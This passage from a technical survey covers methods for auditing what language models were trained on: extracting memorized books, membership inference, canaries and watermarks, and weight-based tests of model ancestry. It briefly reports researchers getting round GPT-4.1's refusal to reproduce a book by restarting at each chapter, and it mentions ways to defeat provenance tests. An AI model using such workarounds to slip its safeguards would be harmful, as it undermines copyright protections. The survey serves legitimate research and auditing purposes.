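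These figures can't be used to rank the models, since Ahmed and colleagues used different settings for each and mostly reported the best run. They are also minimums, because a refusal is evidence of a model's safeguards and indicates very little about its weights. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, but it produced more text when the researchers started again from the beginning of each chapter.

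A larger test, on 81 books, is more controversial. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, report that fine-tuned commercial models reproduced up to 85–90% of books that were not in the fine-tuning data. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, argues that the measurement is invalid because it counts any run of five matching words and pools 100 outputs for each excerpt. The prompts also summarize the excerpt the model should reproduce, so a capable model could rebuild short phrases from the summary. Cooper also notes that nobody ran the procedure on books the models could not have seen.

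Liu and colleagues report other controls, which put the level expected from chance well below their results. But their own breakdown supports part of the criticism. When they fine-tuned on one author and tested on others, 77% of the words they counted as recovered were in runs of only five to nine words. Cooper accepts the longest runs, which reach about 460 words, as genuine. The models clearly memorized parts of these books, but the headline percentage does not reliably measure how much.

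### Finding a substitute for fine-tuning data

Extraction works on texts that a model can recite, and an investigator has to guess which texts to try. When a developer fine-tunes a published model, the investigator has more evidence, because subtracting the published weights from the fine-tuned ones gives the exact change to each weight.

The attacks that recover images don't carry over to text, because words can't change by tiny amounts as pixels can. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, therefore search existing text instead. Their method, SELECT, assumes that the investigator has both sets of weights and knows roughly how the developer trained. It has four steps:

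1. Collect a large pool of public texts and have the final model label them. In a news-sorting task, for example, it assigns each text to a news category.
2. Create stand-ins for the missing checkpoints by mixing the starting and final weights in various proportions.
3. At each of these points, compute the gradient for every labelled text, which shows how training on that text would move the weights. To save computation, SELECT uses only the last layer and compresses each gradient to a few thousand numbers.
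4. Pick texts one at a time, always adding the one that brings the combined movement closest to the direction of the final weights.

The last step matters because the texts with the best individual scores may all be alike. Suppose fine-tuning moved two weights by (3, 3). Texts A and B would each move them by (3, 1), and text C by (0, 3). A and B each point closer to the right direction than C does, but together they give (6, 2), which is no closer than either alone. A and C together give (3, 4), which is nearly the right direction. The formula in the paper adds up the texts' separate scores, which would favour A and B, so the method must be comparing directions to work as described. In the experiments, picking the texts with the best individual scores did worse than picking at random.

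Morris and colleagues tested SELECT by training a fresh copy of the starting model on 1,000 selected texts. For the three classification tasks, they selected the texts from Wikipedia passages and trained GPT-2 medium. For MSMARCO, a collection of web documents, they trained Llama 3.2 3B and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better.

| Fine-tuning data | Random texts | SELECT | Real data |
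|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, four categories (accuracy) | 65.6% | 80.1% | 88.3% |
| DBpedia, 14 categories (accuracy) | 40.2% | 59.9% | 88.0% |
| IMDB, two categories (accuracy) | 55.2% | 63.8% | 80.9% |
| MSMARCO (perplexity) | 3.3 | 2.3 | 2.0 |

The selected texts are clearly useful for training, especially given that the real datasets had 10,000 examples. But some of that usefulness comes from the labels, since a model trained on random passages labelled by the final model still reached 65.6% on AG News.

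SELECT finds texts that work like the original data in training, but they are hardly more similar to that data than random texts are. Morris and colleagues measured the distance between datasets by turning each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and computing how far one set would have to move to match the other. For AG News, the distance was 1.11 for random texts and 1.07 for SELECT, compared with 0.685 for a selection made entirely of real training texts, so SELECT closed about a tenth of the gap. For MSMARCO, the distance was 1.331 for random texts and 1.329 for SELECT.

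Good performance also doesn't show where the real data came from. In a comparison of pools, texts from AG News itself gave 82% accuracy and Wikipedia passages gave 79%. An investigator who saw only those two numbers could hardly conclude that the developer had used news articles. Results improved when the pool contained more of the real training texts, and Morris and colleagues suggest that an investigator might locate leaked data this way. But any selection from such a pool would contain more real texts, so the improvement alone doesn't show that SELECT can distinguish them from the others.

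### Reading the subject of fine-tuning

An investigator who only wants to know the topic of the fine-tuning can compare the two models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) shows that this can work without any text about that topic. The researchers ran both models on 10,000 random web texts, recorded the activations at a middle layer for the first five tokens of each text, and averaged the difference between the models.

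They then interpret the average difference in two ways. First, they find the words it most resembles, which included "Culinary" for a model trained on false facts about baking cakes. Second, they add an enlarged copy of the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it generates text. When they did this to the cake model and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it produced something like a baking manual.

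To avoid relying on their own interpretation, the researchers had an AI agent based on GPT-5 work out the purpose of the fine-tuning from the results. Across 33 fine-tuned models, built on seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, the agent identified the broad purpose more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models, and did over 30 times better on specific details.

One of the 33 models shows how this evidence can mislead. Its developers had trained it only on sequences of numbers, chosen to give the model a preference for cats. The method correctly revealed this preference, but the agent wrongly concluded that the training data had been about cats and pets. The agent still received full marks because it had found the effect of the training.

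The traces are also easy to weaken. Mixing ordinary, unrelated text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed them, and the researchers think this is because the traces come from overfitting to what the fine-tuning texts have in common. In some cases the mixing also made the model learn the intended material less well, so hiding the subject this way might make the fine-tuning less effective. But many developers mix their data anyway, and the researchers warn that results from such narrow fine-tuning may not carry over to broader training, such as turning a base model into a chatbot.

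### Whether a model records when it learned something

Activations can also carry information about the order of training. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on six sets of questions and answers about famous people, one set after another. They replaced every name with a made-up one so the model couldn't draw on what it had learned earlier. They then asked it new questions about these people and averaged its activations for each of the six sets. The six averages lined up in the exact order of training along one direction in activation space.

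The averages could line up even if individual people were impossible to date, so individuals were also tested with a probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as its input. After training on some of the people in the first and last sets, it sorted others it had never seen with more than 90% accuracy. Neighbouring sets were harder to tell apart, particularly early ones. The effect also appeared in Qwen models and in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned with LoRA, where accuracy was about 85%.

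The probe's accuracy fell to 50%, the level of guessing, in each of three controls: shuffling its labels, using a model without the fine-tuning, and training on all six sets mixed together from the start. The signal therefore comes from the order of training. Krasheninnikov and colleagues report that differences in activation size or in the model's confidence don't fully explain it.

It is less clear what the signal measures. When the researchers trained the model on one of the earlier sets again, that set moved to the "most recent" end, and the sets that had followed it sometimes swapped places. Training on a set for 15 passes instead of five also made it look more recent, so an investigator could mistake a text the developer repeated often for one used late in training. Later training on a mixture of all six sets weakened the signal. After 30 passes, the probe's accuracy had fallen to about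 63%, which is above chance but too low to date any single fact with confidence.

The probe also needs examples whose order is already known, which a cooperating trainer could supply but an outsider usually couldn't. An outsider might instead fine-tune a copy of the model on new facts in a known order, find the direction, and use it to date facts the model learned earlier. This might work because the direction was nearly the same in four separate fine-tuning runs from the same starting model. Krasheninnikov and colleagues raise this possibility for the original training data but haven't tested it.

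### What each kind of access yields

| What the investigator has | What they may recover | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| A model and the opening of a heavily memorized text | Exact passages, and occasionally a whole book | Few texts are memorized this well |
| Open weights and a full copy of the text | Confirmation that the model knows particular passages | The investigator must already have the text |
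| Weights from before and after narrow fine-tuning | The subject matter | Mixing in unrelated data hides it |
| The same weights and a large pool of public text | A usable substitute for the fine-tuning data | The substitute barely resembles the original |
| Open weights and some facts learned in a known order | A rough idea of which facts came later | Repetition and later training blur the order |
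| Only the finished model, and an ordinary text from its original training | Usually nothing | The model didn't memorize the text, or can't be made to recite it |

The last row describes most of a large model's training data. Meta trained Llama 3.1 70B on *Sandman Slim*, yet the model can reproduce almost none of it, so failing to extract a book is very weak evidence that the developer didn't train on it.

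## Whether a finished model can prove that a text was used in training

Training on a text usually makes a model slightly better at predicting it, even if the model can't reproduce any of it. Membership inference tests for this improvement. An investigator who already has the text computes a score from the model's predictions and uses it to decide whether the text is a member (in the training data) or a non-member.

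### From a loss threshold to a likelihood ratio

The simplest test classifies a text or image as training data if the model's loss on it falls below a threshold. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, tried this on a classifier trained on half of 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. The test was right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But for the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where it should have been most reliable, it was right only 48% of the time. Some images are so easy that a model has a low loss on them whether or not it trained on them.

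Carlini and colleagues' likelihood-ratio attack, LiRA, corrects for this by comparing the suspect model with reference models whose training data the investigator controls. To test an example x, the investigator does the following:

1. Train many reference models on random samples of similar data, half of them with x and half without.
2. Note the probability p that each one gives to the correct answer for x, and convert it to log(p/(1 − p)), which makes the values roughly follow a bell curve.
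3. Fit one bell curve to the models trained with x and another to the models trained without it.
4. Compute the same value for the suspect model and compare the heights of the two curves at that point:

Λ = (height of the "with x" curve) / (height of the "without x" curve)

Suppose the values average 4 for models trained with x and 2 for models trained without it, and both distributions are normal with a standard deviation of 1. If the suspect model's value is 4, the likelihood ratio is e², or about 7.4, which favours membership. For an example that is easy to predict, the averages might be 6.1 and 6.0. A value of 6.1 would give a ratio of only about 1.005, which is almost no evidence of membership, even though the model's loss is much lower than on the first example.

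The attack also has a version that needs less compute, which trains models only on data without x and checks whether the suspect model's value is unusually high for such models.

### Why a low false positive rate matters

Average accuracy can hide what an accuser needs to know. Carlini and colleagues imagine an attack that identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses for everyone else, and another that is right 50.05% of the time for everybody. Both have the same accuracy, but only the attack that is certain about a few people could support an accusation. They therefore measure how many members an attack catches when it wrongly flags very few non-members. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the results were:

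| Attack | CIFAR-10 images | CIFAR-100 images | WikiText sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| LiRA | 8.4% | 27.6% | 1.4% |

LiRA did worst on the sentences, even though the small language model had trained on each of them 20 times. Large language models typically train on most of their text about once.

Many studies also report the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen member gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

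### Weak results on language models

Training many copies of a large language model costs too much for most investigators, so they usually rely on the suspect model's predictions or on a single reference model. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested five such methods on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. The AUC was below 0.6 for every kind of text except code from GitHub. This fits the estimate from storage capacity that a standard membership test should fail on an average text from a very large corpus.

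Duan and colleagues attribute the attacks' poor performance to the large training sets, the single pass over them, and the overlap between members (texts used in training) and non-members. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in the non-member Wikipedia articles also occurred in the training data. Small changes to a member's wording also led the attacks to confidently class it as a non-member. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) accordingly calls exact membership a "blurred target".

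Earlier papers had reported much better results, largely because their members and non-members came from different periods. In WikiMIA, a popular test set, the members are Wikipedia articles from before 2017 and the non-members are from after 2023. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, trained a classifier only on which words an article contained, without using a language model. At a false positive rate of 5%, it identified 94.7% of the members, compared with 43.2% for the best published attack. Similar methods beat the published attacks on seven other test sets. Even a gap of one month can matter. Papers posted to arXiv in March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, were about 25 times as likely as February's to contain "GPT-4" or a tag used for a conference with a March deadline.

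In *LLM Dataset Inference*, Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) replaced WikiMIA's members with older Wikipedia text that the model had never trained on. A leading attack still separated this text from the benchmark's newer articles with an AUC of 0.7, so relying on it would have led to false accusations against a developer who had left the text out of training.

*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem by using a checkpoint from the middle of training. Because the developer had shuffled the data, text used just before the checkpoint doesn't differ systematically from text used after it. As intended, classifiers that saw only the text could not tell the two groups apart. Six published membership attacks also could not tell them apart when tested on Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The attacks' AUCs ranged from 0.487 to 0.513.

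The loss test works better on heavily repeated text, but it is hard to tell whether repetition is the reason. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (Nik Khah, 2026) counted how often sentences from novels occurred in the public training data of the OLMo 2 models. For sentences with fewer than 1,000 copies, the test had an AUC of 0.57 to 0.66, with no improvement as copies increased. For twelve famous lines with a median of about 1,200 copies, the AUC was 0.83. The non-members used for comparison were mostly slightly altered versions of these lines. Replacing them with newly written prose raised the AUC to 0.94, although the model and the famous lines stayed the same. Lines with that many copies are famous everywhere, so it is hard to separate the effect of exposure from the effect of whatever makes them famous.

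### The strongest attacks

These failures could be due to weak attacks rather than a weak signal. To find out, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025, *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*) trained more than 4,000 reference models and ran LiRA at full strength, using 128 of them per attack. The models they attacked had been trained for one pass over an amount of web text suited to their size.

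| Parameters | AUC |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

Even an attacker with 128 reference models gets limited use from this signal. For a model with 140 million parameters, Hayes and colleagues found that 287 of the 1,000 texts the attack rated most likely to be members were non-members. They also couldn't extract any of the 713 real members in practice, since even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts. Membership inference can therefore detect some texts that extraction misses. Training a model of the same size for ten passes instead of one raised the AUC from 0.573 to 0.797.

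In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) came closer to real conditions by repeating the last 50 billion tokens of OLMo 2 1B's pretraining. They used the developer's own data, order and settings, but replaced 0.135% of the tokens with new documents. They matched these documents in pairs by subject, length and difficulty, and flipped a coin to decide which one of each pair to insert. The developer's released model served as the reference because it had trained on the same data without the new documents.

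In 85.4% of 4,832 pairs of previously unseen documents, the inserted document gained more than its partner. The main test had an AUC of 0.767, but at a false positive rate of 1% it identified only 3.8% of the inserted documents. Allowing for the noise in each document's score raised that share to 8.8%. Without a reference model, no test had an AUC above 0.566.

The results also depended on the document. With a separate threshold for each kind of text, the main test detected 52% of short posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange but only 5.5% of arXiv papers. The rate for papers rose to 41% when they were inserted four times and 79% when they were inserted eight times, although these two figures come from only about 100 pairs each. Fine-tuning the model into a chatbot left 89% of the average effect in place.

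Even with this unusually good reference model, individual accusations are unreliable. If 5% of the suspected documents were used in training, a 3.8% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate mean that about five in six accusations are wrong.

### The missing comparison model

Banaei and colleagues could measure the false positive rate because they knew which documents the model had not seen. An accuser in a dispute over a commercial model doesn't know this, and Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that the accuser therefore can't establish a false positive rate.

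The null hypothesis is that the developer trained the model without the disputed text. To find the test's false positive rate, the accuser would have to train many models without the text and count how often the test wrongly indicated that it was used. This requires the rest of the training data, the developer's methods and enormous computing power. A better attack wouldn't help, because its false positive rate would also have to be measured on models trained without the text.

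Researchers usually run the test on other texts instead, which measures something different. Suppose that models trained without a certain text have a loss of 0 on it half the time and 1 the other half, while their loss on every other unused text is always 1. A test that flags any loss below 0.5 would wrongly flag this text half the time, but researchers who ran it on the other texts would measure an error rate of zero.

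Zhang and colleagues examine three ways of choosing the comparison texts.

Articles published after the training data were collected cannot have been used in training, but they mention newer events and use newer words. A model may therefore predict an older, disputed article more accurately than these later ones, even without having trained on it.

**Debiased sets.** An accuser can reduce this difference by comparing texts from just before and just after the model's cutoff date. This excludes most older works, and the published cutoff date may be wrong. If the developer last collected a newspaper's articles a year before the cutoff, none of the tested articles would be in the training data, even if thousands of older ones were. Recent texts have also had less time to spread across the web, so the model is less likely to have memorized them.

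Maini and colleagues suggest comparing an author's published work with private drafts using dataset inference, which tests a whole collection at once. An arbiter, such as a law-enforcement agency, would get the model's losses from the developer and compute 52 membership scores for each text. Using half of the texts, the arbiter would fit a simple linear model that combines the scores to best separate the published texts from the private ones. A statistical test on the other half would then check whether the combined score still separates them.

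With about 1,000 texts, this method correctly detected training on all 20 parts of the Pile, the dataset used for Pythia, with p-values below 0.1. It raised no false alarms when both groups consisted of unused text. But those groups were random samples of the same material, whereas a finished article is usually better written than its drafts. Nik Khah's results suggest that this difference matters. When he changed one word of a sentence from a novel, the models found the original easier to predict in more than 90% of cases. The difference was about the same whether the original had appeared in the training data once or a hundred times, so it reflected the author's choice of words rather than memorization.

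Publishing a text also changes what other people write. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling chose her hero's name at random and could equally have called him Leo Osborne. A model trained on Wikipedia and fan sites, but not on the novels, would still assign "Harry Potter" a much higher probability than "Leo Osborne" in the novels' text. A fair comparison would require replacing the name everywhere on the web and retraining the model.

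Banaei and colleagues found that arXiv papers they had not inserted into the training data still became easier for the model to predict, apparently because it had trained on other arXiv papers. This gain was nearly twice the additional gain from inserting a paper.

### Evidence with a known error rate

Zhang and colleagues' solution is to let the owner of the text supply the randomness. Before publication, the owner draws a string x at random from a set X, with every string equally likely, and hides it in the text. Such a planted string is called a canary. Later, the owner computes the model's loss on every string in X and ranks them from lowest to highest. If the owner accuses the developer only when x is among the first k, then

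false positive rate ≤ k / |X|

where |X| is the number of strings in the set. The proof is short. Take any model whose training had no connection with the draw. At most k strings can be among its first k, and x is equally likely to be any string in X, so the probability that x is one of those k is at most k/|X|. This is true of every such model, so the owner doesn't need to train any.

For example, a newspaper could add a random nine-digit number to an article. There are a billion possible numbers, so if the real one ranks in the top 1,000, the false positive rate is at most 1,000 in a billion, or one in a million. The newspaper can estimate the rank from a large random sample instead of testing all billion numbers. If it tests 10,000 articles with separate numbers, though, the chance of at least one false match rises to as much as 1%.

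The guarantee fails if the number affects the model in some other way, for instance because readers quote it. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest putting a meaningless string in a part of the web page that visitors don't see. The owner should also be able to prove that they drew the number before training, which they could do with a dated hash of it. Without that proof, they could look for a number that the model happens to favour and claim it as their own.

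The lemma limits how often developers are falsely accused, but not how often developers who used the text go undetected. A developer might remove hidden text when cleaning the data, or the model might not memorize a string it saw only once.

Watermarking spreads the random choice through the wording. A random key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, and the owner publishes text that uses green words more often. A model trained on enough of this text will tend to do the same. If half the vocabulary is green and word choices are independent, a model not trained on the text would produce 70 or more green words out of 100 only about once in 25,000 tries. Zhang and colleagues cite research that detected training on watermarked text that made up as little as 5% of the training data. That share is realistic for a fine-tuning set, but 5% of a 15-trillion-token corpus is 750 billion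 tokens, far more than any author could supply.

Both methods require preparation before publication. For existing works, Zhang and colleagues recommend extraction, which provides convincing evidence when a model outputs a long, distinctive passage. They estimate the false positive rate as roughly

|P| / |U|

where |P| is the number of prompts the accuser might try and |U| is the number of plausible outputs. If a passage has 50 tokens and each could plausibly have been either of two words, there are 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, possible passages. An accuser who tried a million prompts would then have about a one-in-a-billion chance of getting the right passage from a model that had never seen it.

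This estimate is less rigorous than the lemma because it assumes all outputs are equally likely and because nobody can count them exactly. For long passages, the margin is so large that these problems hardly matter. The greater limitation is that most training texts can't be extracted, and when a passage can be, the model may have learned it from someone else's copy.

### Whether testing a whole collection helps

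The main argument for dataset inference is that authors and publishers usually own many texts, and weak evidence from each can add up to strong evidence about the whole collection. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes a single text's presence in the training data as close to undetectable, but pooling evidence across texts as a much easier problem. Banaei and colleagues' experiment supports this. With their exact reference model, 13 matched pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detecting training at the 5% significance level. They needed 14 pairs with a model trained on the same data in a different order, and 87 with a public checkpoint from before the final stage.

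Other researchers have tried to run such tests without the model's probabilities. *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) fine-tunes the suspect model on part of the disputed collection and measures how much its outputs change on the rest. The change is larger if the model had already trained on the collection. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) also works from outputs alone, but excludes cases where the developer used less than half of the collection. This is a significant limitation because a developer who filters or samples web data may well use only a small part of a publisher's archive.

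Pooling reduces random error, but it can't remove a systematic difference between the disputed texts and the comparison texts. Banaei and colleagues compared 13 arXiv papers with StackExchange posts, none of which had been used in training, and the test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials. A larger collection would make the wrong answer look more certain. Zhang and colleagues' objection therefore also applies to dataset inference whenever the owner chooses the comparison texts after publication.

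A publisher could meet most of the objection by choosing at random which version of a text to publish. Banaei and colleagues' own test is valid because coin flips decided which documents to insert. Similarly, a publisher could prepare two equally finished versions of each of 20 articles, flip a coin for each article, publish the chosen version and keep the other secret. There are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible sets of published versions. If the actual set ranks above all the others when scored with the model, the probability of a false positive is about one in a million by the ranking lemma. The lemma would still require that nobody had quoted or imitated the published versions in other training data, so this would work better for obscure articles than for famous ones.

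### Use as legal evidence

According to Zhang and colleagues, claimants in lawsuits over training data typically rely on extraction, presenting outputs that reproduce protected works. Examples include the *New York Times* suit against OpenAI and the Getty Images suit against Stability AI. A group of authors suing OpenAI used weaker evidence by showing that ChatGPT could summarize their books. Zhang and colleagues point out that a model could learn to do that from the books' Wikipedia pages.

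How much a membership score should count depends on what a claimant has to prove. If other evidence puts the probability that the text was used at 50%, a positive result with Banaei and colleagues' error rates would raise it to 79%. That could matter in a civil case, where a claimant usually has to show that their account is more probable than not. But the calculation requires a known false positive rate, which Zhang and colleagues say an outsider doesn't have. Under the French Senate's bill on presumed use, a claimant would have to prove less, so a membership score might be enough to shift the burden of proof to the developer.

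A developer who kept a training log could produce it as evidence of whether the model was trained on a disputed text. But a developer can sometimes forge a log that leaves the text out, so a court would need to know that the log was written during training and not changed afterward.

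## Whether open weights show that one model came from another

A developer who suspects a rival of building on its model can compare the two models' weights directly if both sets are public. This usually gives far stronger evidence than a publisher can get when it suspects a developer of using its articles, because the publisher has to look for a small effect in a model's predictions.

### Why ancestry leaves a strong trace

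The main evidence is the order of the hidden units, the neurons in the layers between input and output. This order depends on the random starting weights and has no effect on the network's output. If unit 3 in one network responds to French text, the matching unit in an unrelated network could be in any position. Fine-tuning changes each unit's weights a little but doesn't tend to reorder the units, so unit 3 of a fine-tuned model still resembles unit 3 of its parent.

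Two unrelated networks with ten hidden units each would have their units in the same order by chance once in 3,628,800 cases. Each feed-forward layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 units, and specifying their order takes about 177,000 bits. Identifying one parent among two million models takes 21 bits.

### An exact test of independence

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) builds a statistical test on this symmetry. The null hypothesis is that the two models' weights are independent, which is true if both models started from independent random weights. The test treats only the starting weights as random and counts the data, their order and the settings as part of the training method. Two models with separate random starts are therefore independent in this sense even if they were trained on identical data, or if one was distilled from the other's outputs.

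To judge whether two models are suspiciously similar, an investigator needs to know how similar unrelated models would be. Retraining one of them from many new random starts would cost far too much. Zhu and colleagues shuffle its hidden units instead:

1. Measure the similarity between models A and B, for example by the distance between their weights.
2. Shuffle A's hidden units at random, moving each unit's connections with it, and measure the similarity to B again.
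3. Repeat this until there are 99 shuffled copies.
4. Rank the original among the copies. If it is more similar to B than all 99 of them, the p-value is 1/100.

The p-value is exact because of two properties of A's training. First, random initialization is equally likely to put the units in any order. Second, ordinary training treats all units alike, so shuffling the units at the start would only have shuffled them in the final model. The same training was therefore as likely to produce any of the shuffled copies as the original. If B is unrelated to A, the original and its 99 copies are all equally likely to be the most similar to B, so the original ranks first with a probability of exactly 1 in 100.

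This holds whatever data either developer used, which is not true of membership tests on existing texts. All the copies of A share the same training data, and the proof assumes nothing about B except that it is independent of A.

The simple form of the argument doesn't hold for training methods that treat units differently, such as one that sets each unit's learning rate by its position. It also doesn't hold for dropout, but Zhu and colleagues prove a version that does.

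Getting a very small p-value this way would take a huge number of copies, so the main test uses a shortcut. For each layer, it computes the cosine similarity between every unit in A and every unit in B, which measures how closely their lists of weights point in the same direction. It then finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total similarity and checks whether matched units have the same positions, using Spearman's rank correlation:

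r = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (h(h² − 1))

Here h is the number of units and dᵢ is the difference in position between unit i and its match. If units 1 to 5 of A match units 1, 2, 4, 3 and 5 of B, two of the differences are 1 and the rest are 0, so r is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. For unrelated models the matching is random and r averages zero. With 14,336 units the standard deviation of r is about 0.008, so even an r of 0.1 would be extremely unlikely by chance. A standard formula converts r into an approximate p-value, which is very close to the exact one when there are thousands of units.

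Finally, the test combines the layers' p-values using Fisher's method, which adds their logarithms. The p-values are independent because shuffling the units of one layer doesn't affect the others. If each of 32 layers had an unremarkable p-value of 0.1, the combined p-value would be about one in 60 million.

### Results on public models

Zhu and colleagues tested 21 public models with the Llama 7B architecture, trained from six separate starting points. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 were related. The test identified all 69, each with a p-value below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, about the smallest number the software could represent. For the 141 unrelated pairs, the p-values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as expected for unrelated models. A threshold of 1% would therefore wrongly flag one or two of those pairs on average, but an investigator can set a far stricter threshold and still catch every related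 pair.

The related models include Llemma, a mathematics model descended from Llama 2. Its developers trained it on a further 750 billion tokens, 37.5% of the amount used to train Llama 2. Its p-value against Llama 2 was still below the smallest number the computer could represent.

Among larger models, the test linked Miqu-70B, a leaked Mistral model, to Llama 2 70B. Two other models with the same architecture, Llama 3.1 70B and Palmyra-Fin 70B, had p-values of 0.57 and 0.54 against Llama 2 70B.

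Comparing outputs worked much less well. Code Llama's next-word predictions differed more from those of its parent, Llama 2, than the first Llama model's did, even though Meta had trained the first Llama separately.

Zhu and colleagues also checked that their tests don't mistake similar training for shared origin. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models on the same dataset, with different random initial weights and data orders. At four checkpoints, up to 18 billion tokens into training, the p-values from the matching tests on weights and on activations ranged from 0.12 to 0.82.

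The test can also show which parts of a model came from another model. StripedHyena-Nous-7B has a different architecture from Mistral 7B but took some layers from it. In the first block, the query matrix of the attention layer (the part that combines information from different tokens) had a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁹⁰ when compared with Mistral's. Two of the feed-forward matrices had p-values of 0.52 and 0.72, so they showed no sign of copying.

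A positive result shows that two models are related but not how. Either may be the parent of the other, or both may descend from a third model. Two developers who happened to use the same code and random seed would also get a positive result, since their models would have the same starting weights. Someone who shuffles a copied model's hidden units can defeat this version of the test without changing the model's output, though other tests still work after such changes.

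### Directions, spectra and seeds

Another method, HuRef (Zeng et al., 2024), compares the directions of weights and of products of attention matrices. Comparing products is useful because someone could alter a model's query and key matrices in ways that cancel out, leaving their product, and therefore the model's attention, unchanged.

*Transformers Are Born Biased* (Li, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested both HuRef scores on descendants of Llama 2 7B. Models fine-tuned on up to 48 billion tokens scored at least 0.98. Code Llama, trained on 500 billion further tokens, scored 0.69 for the weights and 0.34 for the products. Li and colleagues counted both Code Llama scores as misses. But the products of unrelated small models scored only 0.01 to 0.03 in another of their experiments, so a lower threshold might have caught Code Llama.

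In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) compare models using singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs along its main directions. For each matrix, they take the square root of the sum of the squared singular values. This gives one number per layer, and they correlate the sequences from two models. Across more than 110 pairs, scores were generally lowest for models of independent origin, higher for models of different sizes from the same series, and highest for models built on the same base. A separate measure compares the directions themselves and can distinguish between models with the same base, such as those fine-tuned on different amounts of data.

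The middle group makes such scores harder to use as evidence of descent. Models of different sizes in a series share an architecture and a training pipeline, but not necessarily any weights. A score that is higher for them than for unrelated models must partly reflect how a developer trains its models, so a rival that trained its own model the same way could also get a high score.

Li and colleagues looked for a trace of the random seed itself. They found that even an untrained language model predicts some tokens far more often than others. When they gave small untrained models random text, one predicted its most common token 58.5 times as often as expected by chance. Which token was most common depended on the seed, and training didn't entirely erase the underlying bias.

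Their test gives two models the same random inputs and selects the final-layer values that are highest on average in both models. It then checks whether these values rise and fall together across the inputs more than they would in two tables of random numbers. Each of four 12-layer models trained on about 10 billion tokens matched its own starting weights, with p-values below 0.003. None matched another model's starting weights at the 1% level, even though all four had trained on the same data in the same order.

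For descendants of Llama 2, the signal weakened with further training. The p-value was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for three models fine-tuned on up to 1.8 billion tokens, but 0.002 for Code Llama. Zhu and colleagues' test gave a p-value below 10⁻³⁰⁷ for Code Llama, so matching hidden units is much stronger evidence of descent. The seed trace may be more useful for checking whether a claimed random start led to the final model, though the evidence for this use comes from small models.

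### Calibrated scores and merged models

A disputed model may have many possible parents, and downloading them all is slow. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a tool that reads only 100–300 megabytes of a 7-billion-parameter model instead of about 15 gigabytes. It samples about half a million weights for each type of matrix. The matrix's role, layer and size determine which positions it samples, so they are the same in any two models of the same shape. A copy of Mistral 7B compressed to about 4 bits per weight had a cosine similarity of 0.998 to the original, compared with 0.003 for an unrelated model of the same shape.

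The tool combines this similarity with three other signals: how much the weights vary in each layer, the small vectors that rescale or shift a layer's values, and singular values. A simple statistical model turns the four signals into a probability. The tool reports a match if the probability is 0.90 or above and an inconclusive result if it is between 0.50 and 0.90.

Bin Adil and Aamir tested the method on real models whose developers had documented the parent. It identified the correct parent for all 13 models in the main test and gave no false positives in 107 comparisons between models with no known relation. The lowest score for a true parent was 0.94, and the highest for an unrelated model was 0.66.

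These results are encouraging, but 107 comparisons can't establish a very low false positive rate. If the true rate were 2.8%, there would be about a 5% chance of no false alarms in 107 independent comparisons. The actual comparisons reuse the same models, so they are not fully independent. The statistical model learned its probabilities from synthetic examples, and its designers advise relying on the rankings and thresholds more than on the exact values. An exact p-value doesn't have this problem, because its error rate follows from the proof.

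The tool can also analyze merged models, which developers make by blending the weights of several fine-tuned models. Suppose a base model has the weights (10, 10), fine-tune A has (11, 10), fine-tune B has (10, 12), and the merged model has (10.6, 10.8). Subtracting the base gives

(0.6, 0.8) = 0.6 × (1, 0) + 0.4 × (0, 2)

so the merged model is 60% A and 40% B. Subtracting the base matters because fine-tunes of the same base are nearly identical. Their raw weights say little about the proportions, whereas the changes that different fine-tuning runs make usually point in quite different directions.

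Monarch-7B's author published merge proportions of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and the tool recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. For another merge, the proportions it recovered for the attention layers varied from layer to layer and had a correlation of 0.999 with the published recipe.

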